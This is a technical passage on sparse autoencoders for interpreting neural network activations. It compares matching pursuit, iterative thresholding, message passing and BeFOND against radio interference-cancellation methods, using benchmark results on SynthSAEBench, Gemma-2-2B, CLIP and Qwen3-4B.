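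Adding external noise to sums carrying about 0.5 bits per dimension removed much of the elaborate decoders' advantage. For the smaller alphabets, matching pursuit with plain matched filters did as well as matching pursuit with the lasso, or better. Clipping the entries of the sum to a limited range especially hurt the decoder that subtracted all its guesses at once, making it worse than decoding without cancellation. Cancellation relies on the sum being linear in the signals, and after clipping it no longer is.

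The best decoders needed several orders of magnitude more computation than a single pass of matched filters.

### The matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder

Nobody can supply the codebook for a language model, so Costa, Fel and colleagues learn it together with the decoder in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and a companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). Their matching-pursuit SAE has no separate encoder matrix. It subtracts a learned offset from the activation, runs a fixed number of matching-pursuit steps with its current dictionary, and adds up the chosen directions. Training adjusts the dictionary to reduce the error remaining after the last step.

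The design is meant for features that form hierarchies. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents in one pass, which works reliably only if the feature directions are nearly orthogonal. *From Flat to Hierarchical* argues that concepts at different levels, such as "animal" and "dog", may have orthogonal directions while concepts at the same level overlap considerably. Matching pursuit can handle strong overlaps because it removes each feature before selecting the next. On synthetic trees of features, the matching pursuit SAE preserved the structure within and between levels, which existing SAEs could not do faithfully.

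Costa and colleagues also trained the matching-pursuit SAE and four ordinary kinds on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. With a dictionary of 1,000 directions, the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed the images better for any given number of active latents. With ten active latents, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. Its first steps tended to select latents that looked like whole digits, and later steps added individual pen strokes.

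The directions in its dictionary overlapped more than those in the ordinary SAEs' dictionaries, but the ones it selected for any one image overlapped less. Cancellation should have this effect, because once the decoder has subtracted a direction, similar directions can account for little of what remains.

These results mostly concern reconstruction and the appearance of the latents. MNIST has no list of true features against which to check them.

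### A direction midway between two features

Matching pursuit can reconstruct an activation perfectly and still get every feature wrong. Suppose features 1 and 2 have the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are active with strength 1, so that h = (1, 1). A third feature is inactive, and its direction, (0.71, 0.71), lies midway between them. The readings are 1 for each active feature and 1.41 for the third. Matching pursuit selects the third feature because its reading is the largest, and subtracting 1.41 times its direction leaves no residual. The procedure therefore stops after one step, with two misses and a false alarm.

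Other sparse decoders would make the same mistake. Exhaustive search would return the one-feature solution because it uses fewer features than the two-feature one, and basis pursuit would return it because its total strength is 1.41 rather than 2. With this dictionary, the activation alone does not determine which features are active, and a decoder could identify them only by also using how often each feature occurs.

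Greedy selection causes an additional error when the third direction points partly out of the plane. Suppose it is (0.61, 0.61, 0.5), while the two active features remain in the first two dimensions. Its reading of 1.22 is still the highest, so matching pursuit again selects it first. The next two steps find the active features but give each a strength of only 0.25, and the third direction keeps its false strength of 1.22.

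Basis pursuit recovers the true strengths here because no others reproduce h exactly. Orthogonal matching pursuit also recovers them, since refitting all three strengths sets the false one to zero. Plain matching pursuit can also remove the error over many more steps if it accepts negative readings. The matching-pursuit SAE keeps the false strength because it always takes the highest reading, and the third direction's reading is now negative.

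This confusion should be very rare among the true features of SynthSAEBench. It requires a third direction whose overlaps with two equally strong active features add up to more than 1, whereas the average overlap with a feature's closest neighbour is only 0.15. But an SAE learns its own dictionary, and training can create directions midway between features. If two features often occur together, a latent midway between them represents both in one step, which leaves the remaining steps for other features.

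Such a latent also does little harm to reconstruction when only one of the two features is active. If h = (1, 0), subtracting its projection onto the midway direction leaves (0.5, −0.5), and a second latent along that difference removes the rest. Because later steps of matching pursuit can remove the error left by wrong directions, training on reconstruction error does little to correct those directions.

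### Results on artificial and real activations

The results on SynthSAEBench fit this explanation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on the benchmark. The matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance, but their latents matched the true directions poorly and were poor detectors of the true features. This pattern persisted across different feature correlations, firing probabilities and hierarchy depths.

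Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's clearest evidence comes from varying the layer's width from 1,536 down to 256 dimensions, with 25 latents active per input. Narrower layers force the same features to overlap more. As the overlap grew, explained variance fell for every other kind of SAE but rose for matching pursuit, even though its latents recovered the true features less and less well. They conclude that a more expressive encoder can exploit the overlaps to reconstruct activations without learning the features.

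In a narrow layer, a good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has learned anything. By a rough calculation using the normal approximation, 25 directions chosen by matching pursuit from 4,096 random ones would account for about 15% of an activation's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 30% in 768 and 65% in 256. The share rises because, in fewer dimensions, the closest of the random directions tends to be closer to whatever remains of the activation at each step.

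Unequal strengths help in radio, but their effect on the benchmark was mixed. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary more between inputs, all five kinds of SAE learned more accurate directions but detected features less accurately. Weak occurrences of a feature were harder to distinguish from crosstalk.

*Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, December 2025) reported similar problems on a real model. Chanin trained matching-pursuit SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and compared them with two ordinary designs at the same numbers of active latents, about 85 and 265. The matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better in every comparison, but they did markedly worse when he used one or 16 of their latents to classify texts in more than 140 datasets.

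They also did worse on a test of feature absorption, a problem that a hierarchical design might be expected to solve. In absorption, a latent for a general feature fails to activate when a more specific feature is active, because the specific latent has taken over part of the general one's direction. For example, "animal" is active whenever "dog" is, so, as in the midway example, a latent midway between their directions explains both in one step. The "animal" latent still activates for cats but not for dogs.

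Training also took about a day, compared with two hours for an ordinary SAE, because each step of matching pursuit takes as much computation as an ordinary SAE's whole encoder. Chanin advised against matching-pursuit SAEs as a first choice for practical interpretability work, though he found them promising for research on new designs. He described his tests as not rigorous, and they cover only one layer of one model, but their results agree with those from the benchmark, where the true features are known.

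*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) does not train its dictionary directions, so training cannot adapt them to the decoder. It builds the dictionary from activations that the model has produced, adding those that matching pursuit approximates worst with the existing entries. This takes about 1% of the time and data needed for an SAE, which made it possible to analyse Llama-3.1 405B, a very large open model, on a single consumer graphics card. Reconstruction is usually somewhat worse than with an SAE. The entries are also unlikely to be individual features, because each stored activation is a sum of many features.

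Another option is to subtract less aggressively. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), a follow-up to SynthSAEBench, an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 searched largely on its own for better SAE designs. It raised the best SAE's F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised probes. Unsupervised training can therefore find equally good readouts, at least on this benchmark.

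One of the agent's changes was an encoder that passes the residual through the same weights again and uses the result to adjust its first estimates. A few such rounds improved detection of true features. More than three rounds seemed to bring back the problem seen with matching pursuit, where explained variance rises but the latents no longer follow the true features.

The gains may be partly specific to the benchmark, because the agent optimised its designs for that one set of artificial features. On language models, the refinement seemed to fail at the strength that worked on the benchmark, and at lower strengths its effect was too small to distinguish from noise.

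## Joint iterative cancellation

Matching pursuit sets one estimate at a time and, in its basic form, never revises it. A receiver can instead estimate all the signals at once, subtract from each reading the crosstalk predicted from the other estimates, and repeat. Radio engineers call this parallel interference cancellation. The AI agent's encoder in the previous section does something similar when it passes the residual through the same weights again.

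### Correcting every estimate at once

Let f̂_i be the current estimate of feature i's strength. One round of parallel cancellation replaces it with

$$\hat f_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i\cdot h - \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,\hat f_j \;=\; \hat f_i + w_i\cdot\Big(h-\sum_j \hat f_j w_j\Big)$$

The two forms are equal because w_i has length 1. In the second form, the receiver applies a matched filter to the part of the activation that the estimates don't explain and adds the result to the old estimate.

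In the near-far example, with strengths 10 and 1 and an overlap of 0.2, the estimates develop as follows.

| Round | Strong feature | Weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Matched filter | 10.2 | 3 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 10.008 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 9.984 | 0.998 |

Each pair of rounds makes the errors 25 times smaller. Successive cancellation stopped at 10.2 and 0.96.

The corrections can also overshoot. If three features of strength 1 are active and every pair overlaps by 0.6, each matched filter outputs 2.2. The next two rounds give estimates of −0.44 and 2.73, and the error grows by a fifth each round. In this example, applying only half of each correction makes the estimates converge toward the true value of 1, starting with 2.2, 0.88 and 1.01.

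Full corrections converge only if the largest eigenvalue of the table of overlaps between the participating directions is below 2. For k random directions in d dimensions, this eigenvalue is about (1 + √(k/d))², so the load k/d must stay below 0.17. The 34 active features of the example layer meet this condition easily, and their errors more than halve in each round. For all 16,384 features together, the largest eigenvalue is above 21, so the decoder has to keep most features out of the subtraction.

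### Thresholds and message passing

Iterative thresholding does this by setting small estimates to zero after each correction:

$$\hat f \;\leftarrow\; S\big(\hat f + \eta\, W^{\top}(h - W\hat f)\big)$$

The columns of W are the feature directions, η is the step size and S is the threshold. Soft thresholding subtracts a constant from every estimate and sets negative results to zero. With soft thresholding and a small enough step, the iteration converges to the lasso solution. Hard thresholding keeps the k largest estimates unchanged, so it does not understate strengths, but it requires choosing k.

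If the feature estimates start at zero, the first soft-thresholding round computes max(ηw_i · h − c, 0), where c is the constant. This is the encoder of a standard SAE whose reading and writing directions are the same. Vompa describes a ReLU encoder as a learned thresholding algorithm without the iterations, and a TopK encoder as a single hard-thresholding step. Transformers can implement the iterated version across their layers, so a language model could in principle store features more densely than a one-pass SAE can recover. It is unknown whether trained models do this.

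Approximate message passing adds one term to the residual:

$$r^{t} = h - W\hat f^{\,t} + \frac{k_t}{d}\, r^{t-1}, \qquad \hat f^{\,t+1} = S\big(\hat f^{\,t} + W^{\top} r^{t}\big)$$

Here k_t is the number of nonzero estimates in round t, and S is soft thresholding. The receiver computes the estimates from the same directions it uses to check them, so their errors are correlated with those directions. The added term cancels the effect of this correlation, and for large random codebooks the remaining crosstalk then behaves like fresh Gaussian noise in every round.

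The method grew out of work on CDMA. In 2003, Yoshiyuki Kabashima derived a multiuser detector from belief propagation, a general algorithm for probabilistic inference. The derivation relies on sums of many small interference terms being nearly normally distributed. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari introduced the version for compressed sensing in 2009.

After each round, the variance of the remaining crosstalk is therefore the total squared error of the current estimates divided by d. Before any cancellation, all estimates are zero, so the variance is the familiar kf²/d.

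Suppose the decoder for the example layer is given the exact feature directions and the fact that every active feature has strength 1. It weights each estimate by the probability that the feature is active. The crosstalk spread then falls from 0.21 to about 0.08 after one round, and the second round leaves almost no errors. Real features would be harder to decode because their strengths are usually unknown.

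### Explaining away and the limit of a single projection

In probabilistic inference, the same correction is called explaining away. Wet grass is evidence for both rain and a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely. Since rain also accounts for the wet grass, the sprinkler becomes less likely, even though the roof is not direct evidence about the sprinkler.

A one-pass encoder cannot make this correction in full, because it computes each feature from a single projection v · h. For example, three features could have directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. If their strengths are non-negative and at most two are active, each activation corresponds to exactly one set of strengths, so a decoder that uses both coordinates can recover them all. Reading feature 1 from one projection would require v to be orthogonal to w₂ when features 1 and 2 are active,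 and to w₃ when features 1 and 3 are active, but no direction in the plane is orthogonal to both.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that an encoder that applies a linear map and then a fixed nonlinearity to each output must make errors on some inputs, if at least two features can be active at once and compressed sensing could recover them. They call the shortfall relative to the best sparse code the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. The theorem shows that such an encoder cannot recover all sparse combinations of features, which is compatible with proofs that ReLU encoders succeed for particular distributions.

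Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, extend the result to probabilities. In their model, each feature is independently present or absent, feature i adds a fixed vector φ_i when present, and the noise is normally distributed. They prove that if φ_i is neither orthogonal nor parallel to some other φ_j, no function of one projection gives the exact probability that feature i is present for every input.

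The proof for two features examines how the log-odds of feature 1 change with the activation. With noise of variance 1, the direction of steepest increase is

$$\varphi_1 - c(h)\,\varphi_2$$

where c(h) is the drop in the probability of feature 2 when one learns that feature 1 is present rather than absent. If the activation leaves no doubt about feature 2, c is close to zero and the best local filter is the matched filter for feature 1. If feature 2 is uncertain, the filter should partly avoid φ₂. The right direction therefore depends on the input, whereas a function of one projection can respond to only one direction.

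The limit applies to ReLU encoders and to JumpReLU encoders, which zero every value below a learned threshold. It also applies to BatchTopK and Matryoshka encoders when they use a fixed threshold after training. It does not apply to a plain TopK encoder, because whether a latent fires there depends on all the others.

In Vafaii and colleagues' version of the rain and sprinkler case, rain and the sprinkler each have a probability of 0.1. Rain adds 2 to the lawn's wetness and 3 to the roof's, while the sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn's only. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.05. The table gives the probabilities of rain and sprinkler for a lawn wetness of 2.

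| Method | Roof at 1.5: rain, sprinkler | Roof at 3: rain, sprinkler |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.96, 0.03 |
| Iterative inference | 0.23, 0.23 | 0.97, 0.02 |
| Best single projections | 0.22, 0.14 | 0.96, 0.06 |

A matched filter for the sprinkler would use only the lawn's wetness, so it would give the same reading in both cases. The best single projection subtracts 0.36 times the roof's wetness from the lawn's, much as an MMSE filter would. This fixed weight is too large when the roof is ambiguous and too small when it is clearly wet. The average divergence from the exact probabilities over all inputs is 0.022 nats for the single projections and 0.009 nats for the iterative method.

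The iterative method is also inexact, because it treats the two causes as independent given the data. Vafaii and colleagues prove that it outperforms every single-projection encoder if the overlaps are not too strong. For features of equal length, a length below twice the noise's standard deviation is sufficient. With stronger features, the method can converge to one of several competing explanations.

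### BeFOND

Vafaii and colleagues turned this idea into an SAE without an encoder, called BeFOND. It keeps a probability q_i that feature i is present and stores it as log-odds u_i. In the notation used here, with equal noise variance σ² in every dimension, each round computes

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \frac{\eta}{\sigma^2}\Big(\varphi_i\cdot h - \tfrac12\|\varphi_i\|^2 - \sum_{j\ne i}(\varphi_i\cdot\varphi_j)\,q_j\Big), \qquad q_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u_i}}$$

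The first term is a matched filter and the second is a threshold at half the feature's strength. The sum performs soft parallel cancellation, weighting each interfering feature by the probability that it is present.

Each round starts from the previous round's log-odds and adds the evidence from the same activation again. In an idealised version, T rounds count that evidence T/β times, where β limits how far the estimates move. The main synthetic runs used β = 1.6 and 200 rounds at evaluation, so the evidence would count 125 times. The final values are therefore closer to yes-or-no decisions than to calibrated probabilities.

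BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns. Ordinary gradient descent corrects a feature's direction in proportion to how often the feature is active, so rare features learn slowly. BeFOND's update is

$$\Phi \leftarrow \Phi + \eta_\Phi\big(\langle h\,q^{\top}\rangle - \Phi E\big)E_p^{-1}$$

The columns of Φ are the vectors φ_i, and the angle brackets denote an average over a batch. Entry (i, j) of the table E is the average probability that features i and j are both present, and E_p contains the same quantities computed from the beliefs at the start of the last round. Multiplying by the inverse of E_p roughly divides each correction by the feature's frequency.

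If the two tables match, all directions converge at the same rate. With ordinary gradient descent, the ratio of the slowest direction's convergence time to the fastest's would be at least the ratio of the most common feature's frequency to the rarest's. In SynthSAEBench, firing probabilities range from 0.0005 to 0.4, so the slowest direction would take at least 800 times as long as the fastest. Adam, the optimiser used to train most SAEs, partly compensates, and in an idealised calculation it reduces this minimum to its square root, about 28.

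### Recovery of known features

Vafaii and colleagues, who include one of SynthSAEBench's designers, tested BeFOND on a version of the benchmark in which a child feature's strength no longer scales with its parent's. They used 4,096 latents and varied the layer's width from 1,536 to 256 dimensions. At 384 dimensions, BeFOND's directions had an average similarity of 0.80 with the true ones, compared with 0.71 for JumpReLU and 0.62 for BatchTopK. Matching pursuit was also stable, falling only from 0.71 at 1,536 dimensions to 0.68 at 256. This conflicts with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that matching pursuit's features got worse as overlap grew. The changed benchmark and training settings may explain the difference.

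Versions of BeFOND trained without interactions between features show how much the cancellation term contributes. In 256 dimensions, their average similarity was only 0.28. Restoring the interactions through which features suppress one another raised it to 0.69. Excitatory interactions, which occur between features with negative overlaps, barely helped on their own and activated nearly every feature in the dictionary. These results come from a single training run per version.

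In a second experiment, each SAE had 16,384 latents, one for every true feature, in 768 dimensions. The last column covers the rarest quarter of the features.

| Method | Similarity of directions | Mean F1 | F1 for rare features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka, modified training | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
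| Mean-field inference with Adam | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The mean-field method also infers features over repeated rounds, but trains its dictionary with Adam. The modified Matryoshka SAE restarts latents that have stopped firing and uses a different sparsity and learning-rate schedule. Its row is from one run, while the other rows are averages of three runs.

Matching pursuit does far better here than expected from its earlier results. A likely reason is that a dictionary with room for every feature gains less from directions midway between two features.

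### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Vafaii and colleagues then trained BeFOND and three other methods on 50 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. They first whitened the activations so that all directions had equal variance. For comparison they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs that Google trained on up to 8 billion tokens at these dictionary sizes.

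They used two tests. Sparse probing measures how accurately one or five latents classify texts in 113 tasks. RAVEL measures whether an intervention on the latents can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing the others. The RAVEL score averages the success rate for changing the target attribute and the rate at which the other attributes are preserved. The results for 524,288 latents are as follows.

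| Method | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.773 | 0.814 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 0.774 | 0.813 | 0.743 |
| Mean-field inference with Adam | 0.751 | 0.786 | 0.685 |
| Gemma Scope | 0.774 | 0.811 | 0.756 |
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.817 | 0.827 |

BeFOND leads by 1.5 percentage points with one latent, but the lead almost disappears with five. The other dictionaries evidently contain much the same information but spread it over more latents. BeFOND's gain on RAVEL is much larger and comes from both parts of the score. It changed the target attribute more often than BatchTopK (0.800 against 0.719) and preserved the other attributes better (0.854 against 0.776).

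When the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, BeFOND's single-latent accuracy rose by 1.8 points, compared with about 0.6 for BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

The paper emphasises that BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's single-latent accuracy after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of Gemma Scope's training data. Much of this reduction is not specific to BeFOND, since BatchTopK also matched Gemma Scope on that test with 50 million tokens.

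### Inference or dictionary learning

BeFOND changes both the decoder and the way the dictionary learns, and several results help to separate their effects.

Better decoding of a finished dictionary seems to account for little of the gain in detection. On SynthSAEBench, supervised probes detected common features very accurately with one projection each, so the single-projection limit reduces accuracy little there if the reading directions are good. On Gemma, BeFOND's probing accuracy peaked within the first few rounds, whereas RAVEL scores generally kept improving with more rounds, so interventions appear to benefit more than detection from thorough cancellation. Work on other SAEs also suggests that the gain from better decoding is limited, since replacing the encoder of a trained SAE with iterative inference has mostly left the dictionary as the bottleneck.

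Cancellation during training matters much more. Removing the interactions in the experiment affected both how accurately BeFOND learned its directions and how it read them. If two overlapping features are both fitted to the same part of an activation, each learned direction includes part of the other feature's direction.

The learning rule has its clearest effect on rare features. With repeated inference and Adam, the mean-field method reached an F1 of 0.73 on them, against 0.95 for BeFOND. On Gemma, the mean-field method did worse than the one-pass SAEs on both tests, so iterative inference alone was not enough. In another comparison, BeFOND's directions were more accurate after 1,000 updates than those of a version with the same kind of inference and ordinary gradient learning after 100,000, although the researchers tuned each version separately.

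The modified training recipe also helps one-pass SAEs, closing about four fifths of the gap in rare-feature F1 between Matryoshka and BeFOND. Training a one-pass encoder on BeFOND's finished dictionary would show more directly how much the repeated rounds help at inference.

### Thresholding and greedy subtraction on CLIP and Qwen3-4B

Vompa compared joint and successive cancellation in the same training set-up. His iterative hard-thresholding SAE (IHT-SAE) starts with an ordinary TopK encoder, then refines the estimates with the thresholding update above, using learned step sizes and keeping at most 32 latents after each round. The matching-pursuit SAE selects one latent in each of 32 steps.

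He trained both, along with a single-step TopK SAE, on layer 5 of the image encoder CLIP ViT-Base with photographs of pets, and on layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B with simple children's stories. Each dictionary had four times as many latents as the layer had dimensions. The table shows the variance explained on CLIP and the increase in each model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation, averaged over three runs.

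| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT, 8 rounds | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| IHT, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, eight rounds of joint refinement removed 60% of the added loss, nearly as much as matching pursuit. On Qwen3-4B, four rounds made almost no difference and more rounds made the results worse, while matching pursuit again removed about 60%. All the SAEs explained about 99.9% of the variance on Qwen3-4B, so explained variance does not distinguish them.

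Vompa attributes the difference to how quickly feature strengths decay. Orthogonal matching pursuit works well when the strengths, sorted from largest to smallest, shrink by at least a fixed factor at each step. The estimated strengths in Qwen3-4B include extreme outliers, while those in CLIP are more even.

Radio engineers argue for successive cancellation when signals have unequal powers, and the same argument applies to features of unequal strength. In 2,560 dimensions, an outlier of strength 100 adds crosstalk of typical size 2 to every other reading. If the remaining features have strength 1, a one-step TopK encoder will fill most of its 32 places with false detections, which later rounds must undo. Matching pursuit removes the outlier in its first step, leaving 31 places for the other features.

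The explanation is plausible but rests on a comparison of two models that also differ in width, training data and type of input. Removing the outliers from Qwen3-4B's activations and repeating the comparison would test it better. The measurements also cover only reconstruction and its effect on the loss. Matching pursuit has previously reconstructed activations well without finding better features.

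### Computing cost

The largest computation is comparing the activation with every direction in the dictionary, which takes d × N multiplications. An ordinary SAE encoder does this once. The table lists the number of these passes per input, assuming dense arithmetic.

| Method | Approximate number of passes |
|---|---|
| One-pass SAE encoder | 1 |
| Matching pursuit, k steps | k |
| Iterative thresholding or approximate message passing, T rounds | 2T |
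| BeFOND, T rounds | 2T |

The joint methods make two passes per round, one to rebuild the activation from all the estimates and one to compare the residual with every direction. Vompa's 16 rounds of thresholding and 32 steps of matching pursuit therefore take about the same amount of computation. If few estimates are nonzero, software that skips the zeros can avoid almost half of the computation in thresholding.

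For Gemma-2-2B and 524,288 latents, one pass takes 1.2 billion multiplications. BeFOND's evaluation used ten rounds, which take about 24 billion multiplications per token, roughly nine times as many as running the language model. A probe for one feature takes 2,304 multiplications.

Training BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long as training BatchTopK. At the largest dictionary size, BeFOND took 989 seconds per million tokens on eight Nvidia H200 processors, while BatchTopK took 70 seconds. The mean-field method took 78 seconds, even with 20 rounds of inference. Although the mean-field method ran on different software, its speed suggests that much of BeFOND's extra training time goes into its learning rule, including the updates to its prior probabilities, rather than into cancellation.

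## Assumptions of radio receivers that networks may violate

Even with unlimited computation, interference cancellation would rely on assumptions that hold in radio but may fail in a language model. In radio, the receiver has the users' codes, the users transmit independently, and only noise remains after the receiver subtracts their signals. Each signal also has a fixed direction, the sender and receiver are separate devices, and engineers can count the receiver's errors.

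### Known codes

A base station has its users' codes, but anyone interpreting a language model has to estimate the feature directions from its activations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested whether the estimated directions or the decoder causes more of the errors. They built artificial activations from random directions and decoded them with FISTA, a fast version of iterative soft thresholding that solves a separate lasso problem for each input. The last column of the table below shows the correlation between the estimated and true feature strengths, after matching each feature to one estimate.

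| Directions | Decoder | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | at least 0.95 |
| Learned by an SAE | The SAE's encoder | about 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | about 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by alternating FISTA with dictionary updates | FISTA | about 0.75 to 0.95 |

Better decoding of an SAE's dictionary thus left most of the gap open, although it closed part of the gap in some other comparisons. TopK SAEs were an exception when there were few features. With 100 features, their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. With 5,000 features and ten active, a TopK SAE selected about ten features per input, but only 3% of those were active.

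The alternating method also failed on large dictionaries, where its correlation fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main open problem. But a shortage of data may explain much of this failure. They trained on 5,000 activations with ten active features each, so each of the 10,000 features occurred only about five times. In their smaller experiment, with 100 features, the same method reached a correlation of about 0.5 when each feature occurred ten times and 0.98 when each occurred a hundred times. Researchers can collect far more data from a language model, up to hundreds of millions of activations. However, the SAEs gained little or nothing from more data in the smaller experiment, so data alone would not solve their problem. BeFOND is more promising because it improves the dictionary and the inference together.

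On real activations, the differences were much smaller. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using the alternating method's features averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for probes on the raw activations. The classifiers could combine all the features, so their accuracy is weak evidence about whether individual directions are correct.

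Radio engineers sometimes face unknown codes too, for instance when phones in a neighbouring cell interfere. In 1995, Honig, Madhow and Verdú described a blind multiuser detector that needs only the wanted user's code, w_i. It uses the filter v that minimises average output power subject to v · w_i = 1. The constraint preserves the wanted signal, so the output power can be reduced only by suppressing everything else. The solution is proportional to Σ⁻¹w_i, which is the MMSE direction when features are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix Σ can be estimated without codes or labels.

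The method is fragile when w_i is slightly wrong, because the filter then treats part of the wanted signal as interference. Suppose the assumed direction has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the true one, and crosstalk and noise in the example layer have a combined variance of 0.054 in every direction. Compared with a matched filter that uses the same wrong direction, the blind filter's signal-to-interference ratio is about 2% lower for a feature active on 0.2% of inputs and 90% lower for one active on 40%. Rare features are safer because they contribute little to the average power that the filter minimises.

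Labelled examples let us read a property without knowing its code, just as the training sequences that phones transmit let a receiver adjust its filter without a codebook. Not knowing the codes is therefore a serious obstacle to cancellation, which needs the direction of every strong feature, but a smaller one to reading a single property that has labels.

### Independent users

The crosstalk formula kf²/d assumes that overlaps between the active features and the one being read are as often positive as negative. If related features are active together and point in similar directions, their overlaps no longer cancel. For example, 34 active features of strength 1 might each overlap an inactive feature by +0.03, slightly less than the typical random overlap in 768 dimensions. The crosstalk would then add up to 1.02, about as much as the inactive feature would contribute if it were active. With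 random signs, the crosstalk would typically be about 0.17.

Overlap between related features can also be useful. Suppose two features always have equal strengths, f₁ = f₂ = f, and share one dimension, each with a direction of length 1/√2 instead of 1. A readout along either direction gives (f₁ + f₂)/2 = f, so half of each correct reading is crosstalk. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* generalises this. If the strengths of N features vary within only d dimensions, a linear network of width d can reconstruct them all exactly, and the crosstalk on each feature is proportional to its strength. The squared lengths of the directions then add up to d instead of N. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, so it favours this solution.

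The study tested the idea on small networks that compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a 10,000-word vocabulary. In one network, "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled when added together. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only input word. In real passages, the surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of cases. A negative offset and a ReLU suppressed false alarms when similar words appeared without "Beatles".

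Crosstalk cancellation would do harm here. The network stores very little about the word "Beatles" itself, so subtracting the contributions of the band members' surnames from the reading for that word would leave almost nothing.

A linear filter can exploit such correlations instead of removing them. The general MMSE filter does this because the covariance between the activation and feature i includes the directions of the features correlated with feature i.

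This advantage disappears when a feature starts to occur with different features than it did in training. In one experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, a target feature occurred only with features from one half of the list during training and only with features from the other half during testing. With 100 features and enough data, linear probes detected high values of the target with an accuracy of 0.68, compared with 0.88 for the alternating method. FISTA with the true directions reached about 0.97. Decoding each input separately helps here because the features' directions stay the same when their combinations change.

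Correlations also distort the directions that an SAE learns. Suppose a narrow SAE has a latent for feature 1 but none for feature 2. Feature 2 is active on 60% of the inputs that contain feature 1 and on 10% of the others. If the latent fires exactly when feature 1 is active, always with the same value, the direction that minimises the reconstruction error is the difference between the average activations with and without feature 1:

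$$w_1 + (0.6 - 0.1)\,w_2$$

Its cosine similarity with w₁ is 0.89 when w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this effect feature hedging in 2025. A difference-of-means probe has the same bias for the same reason.

Hierarchies are an extreme case, because every input about dogs is also about animals. If 10% of other inputs are about animals, the same calculation gives a latent for "dog" the direction w_dog + 0.9w_animal. Giving "animal" its own latent does not reliably prevent this, because the "dog" latent can still absorb part of the "animal" direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that allowing too few active latents encourages mixtures of correlated features, and that allowing too many permits other wrong mixtures.

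### Noise after subtraction

After cancellation, a radio receiver models what is left as noise without structure. Researchers call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter", and it has a great deal of structure. Shi and colleagues report a formula fitted to SAEs of different widths on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It gives the unexplained share of the variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317}$$

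where M is the number of latents. The share falls from 0.31 with 16,384 latents to 0.22 with a million. The constant 0.186 extrapolates beyond the measured widths, so it does not prove that larger or better dictionaries would leave the same remainder.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the residual into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it cannot. The linear part shrinks as SAEs get wider, while the other part stays mostly constant. The R² of the linear prediction, averaged over dimensions, was between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the SAE.

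Features missing from a dictionary would produce a linear part of the residual, because their contributions stay there and linear filters applied to the activation can partly recover them. A sparsity penalty has a similar effect. If it makes an SAE underestimate every feature's strength by 10%, a tenth of the sum of features stays in the residual, and this is almost proportional to the activation. Larger dictionaries and better estimates of strength can reduce both kinds of error.

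Specialised training data also helps. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-9b activations from clinical text only. These SAEs left a smaller residual than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of it was linearly predictable. A dictionary for one subject has fewer features to cover, so it can include more of the rare ones.

The nonlinear part is harder to explain. It could contain features that do not lie along single directions, errors that depend on which latents fire, or a dense component in which many dimensions vary at once. SAEs trained on this part alone left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for SAEs trained on the linear part. This difference is too small to show that one part consists of features and the other of noise.

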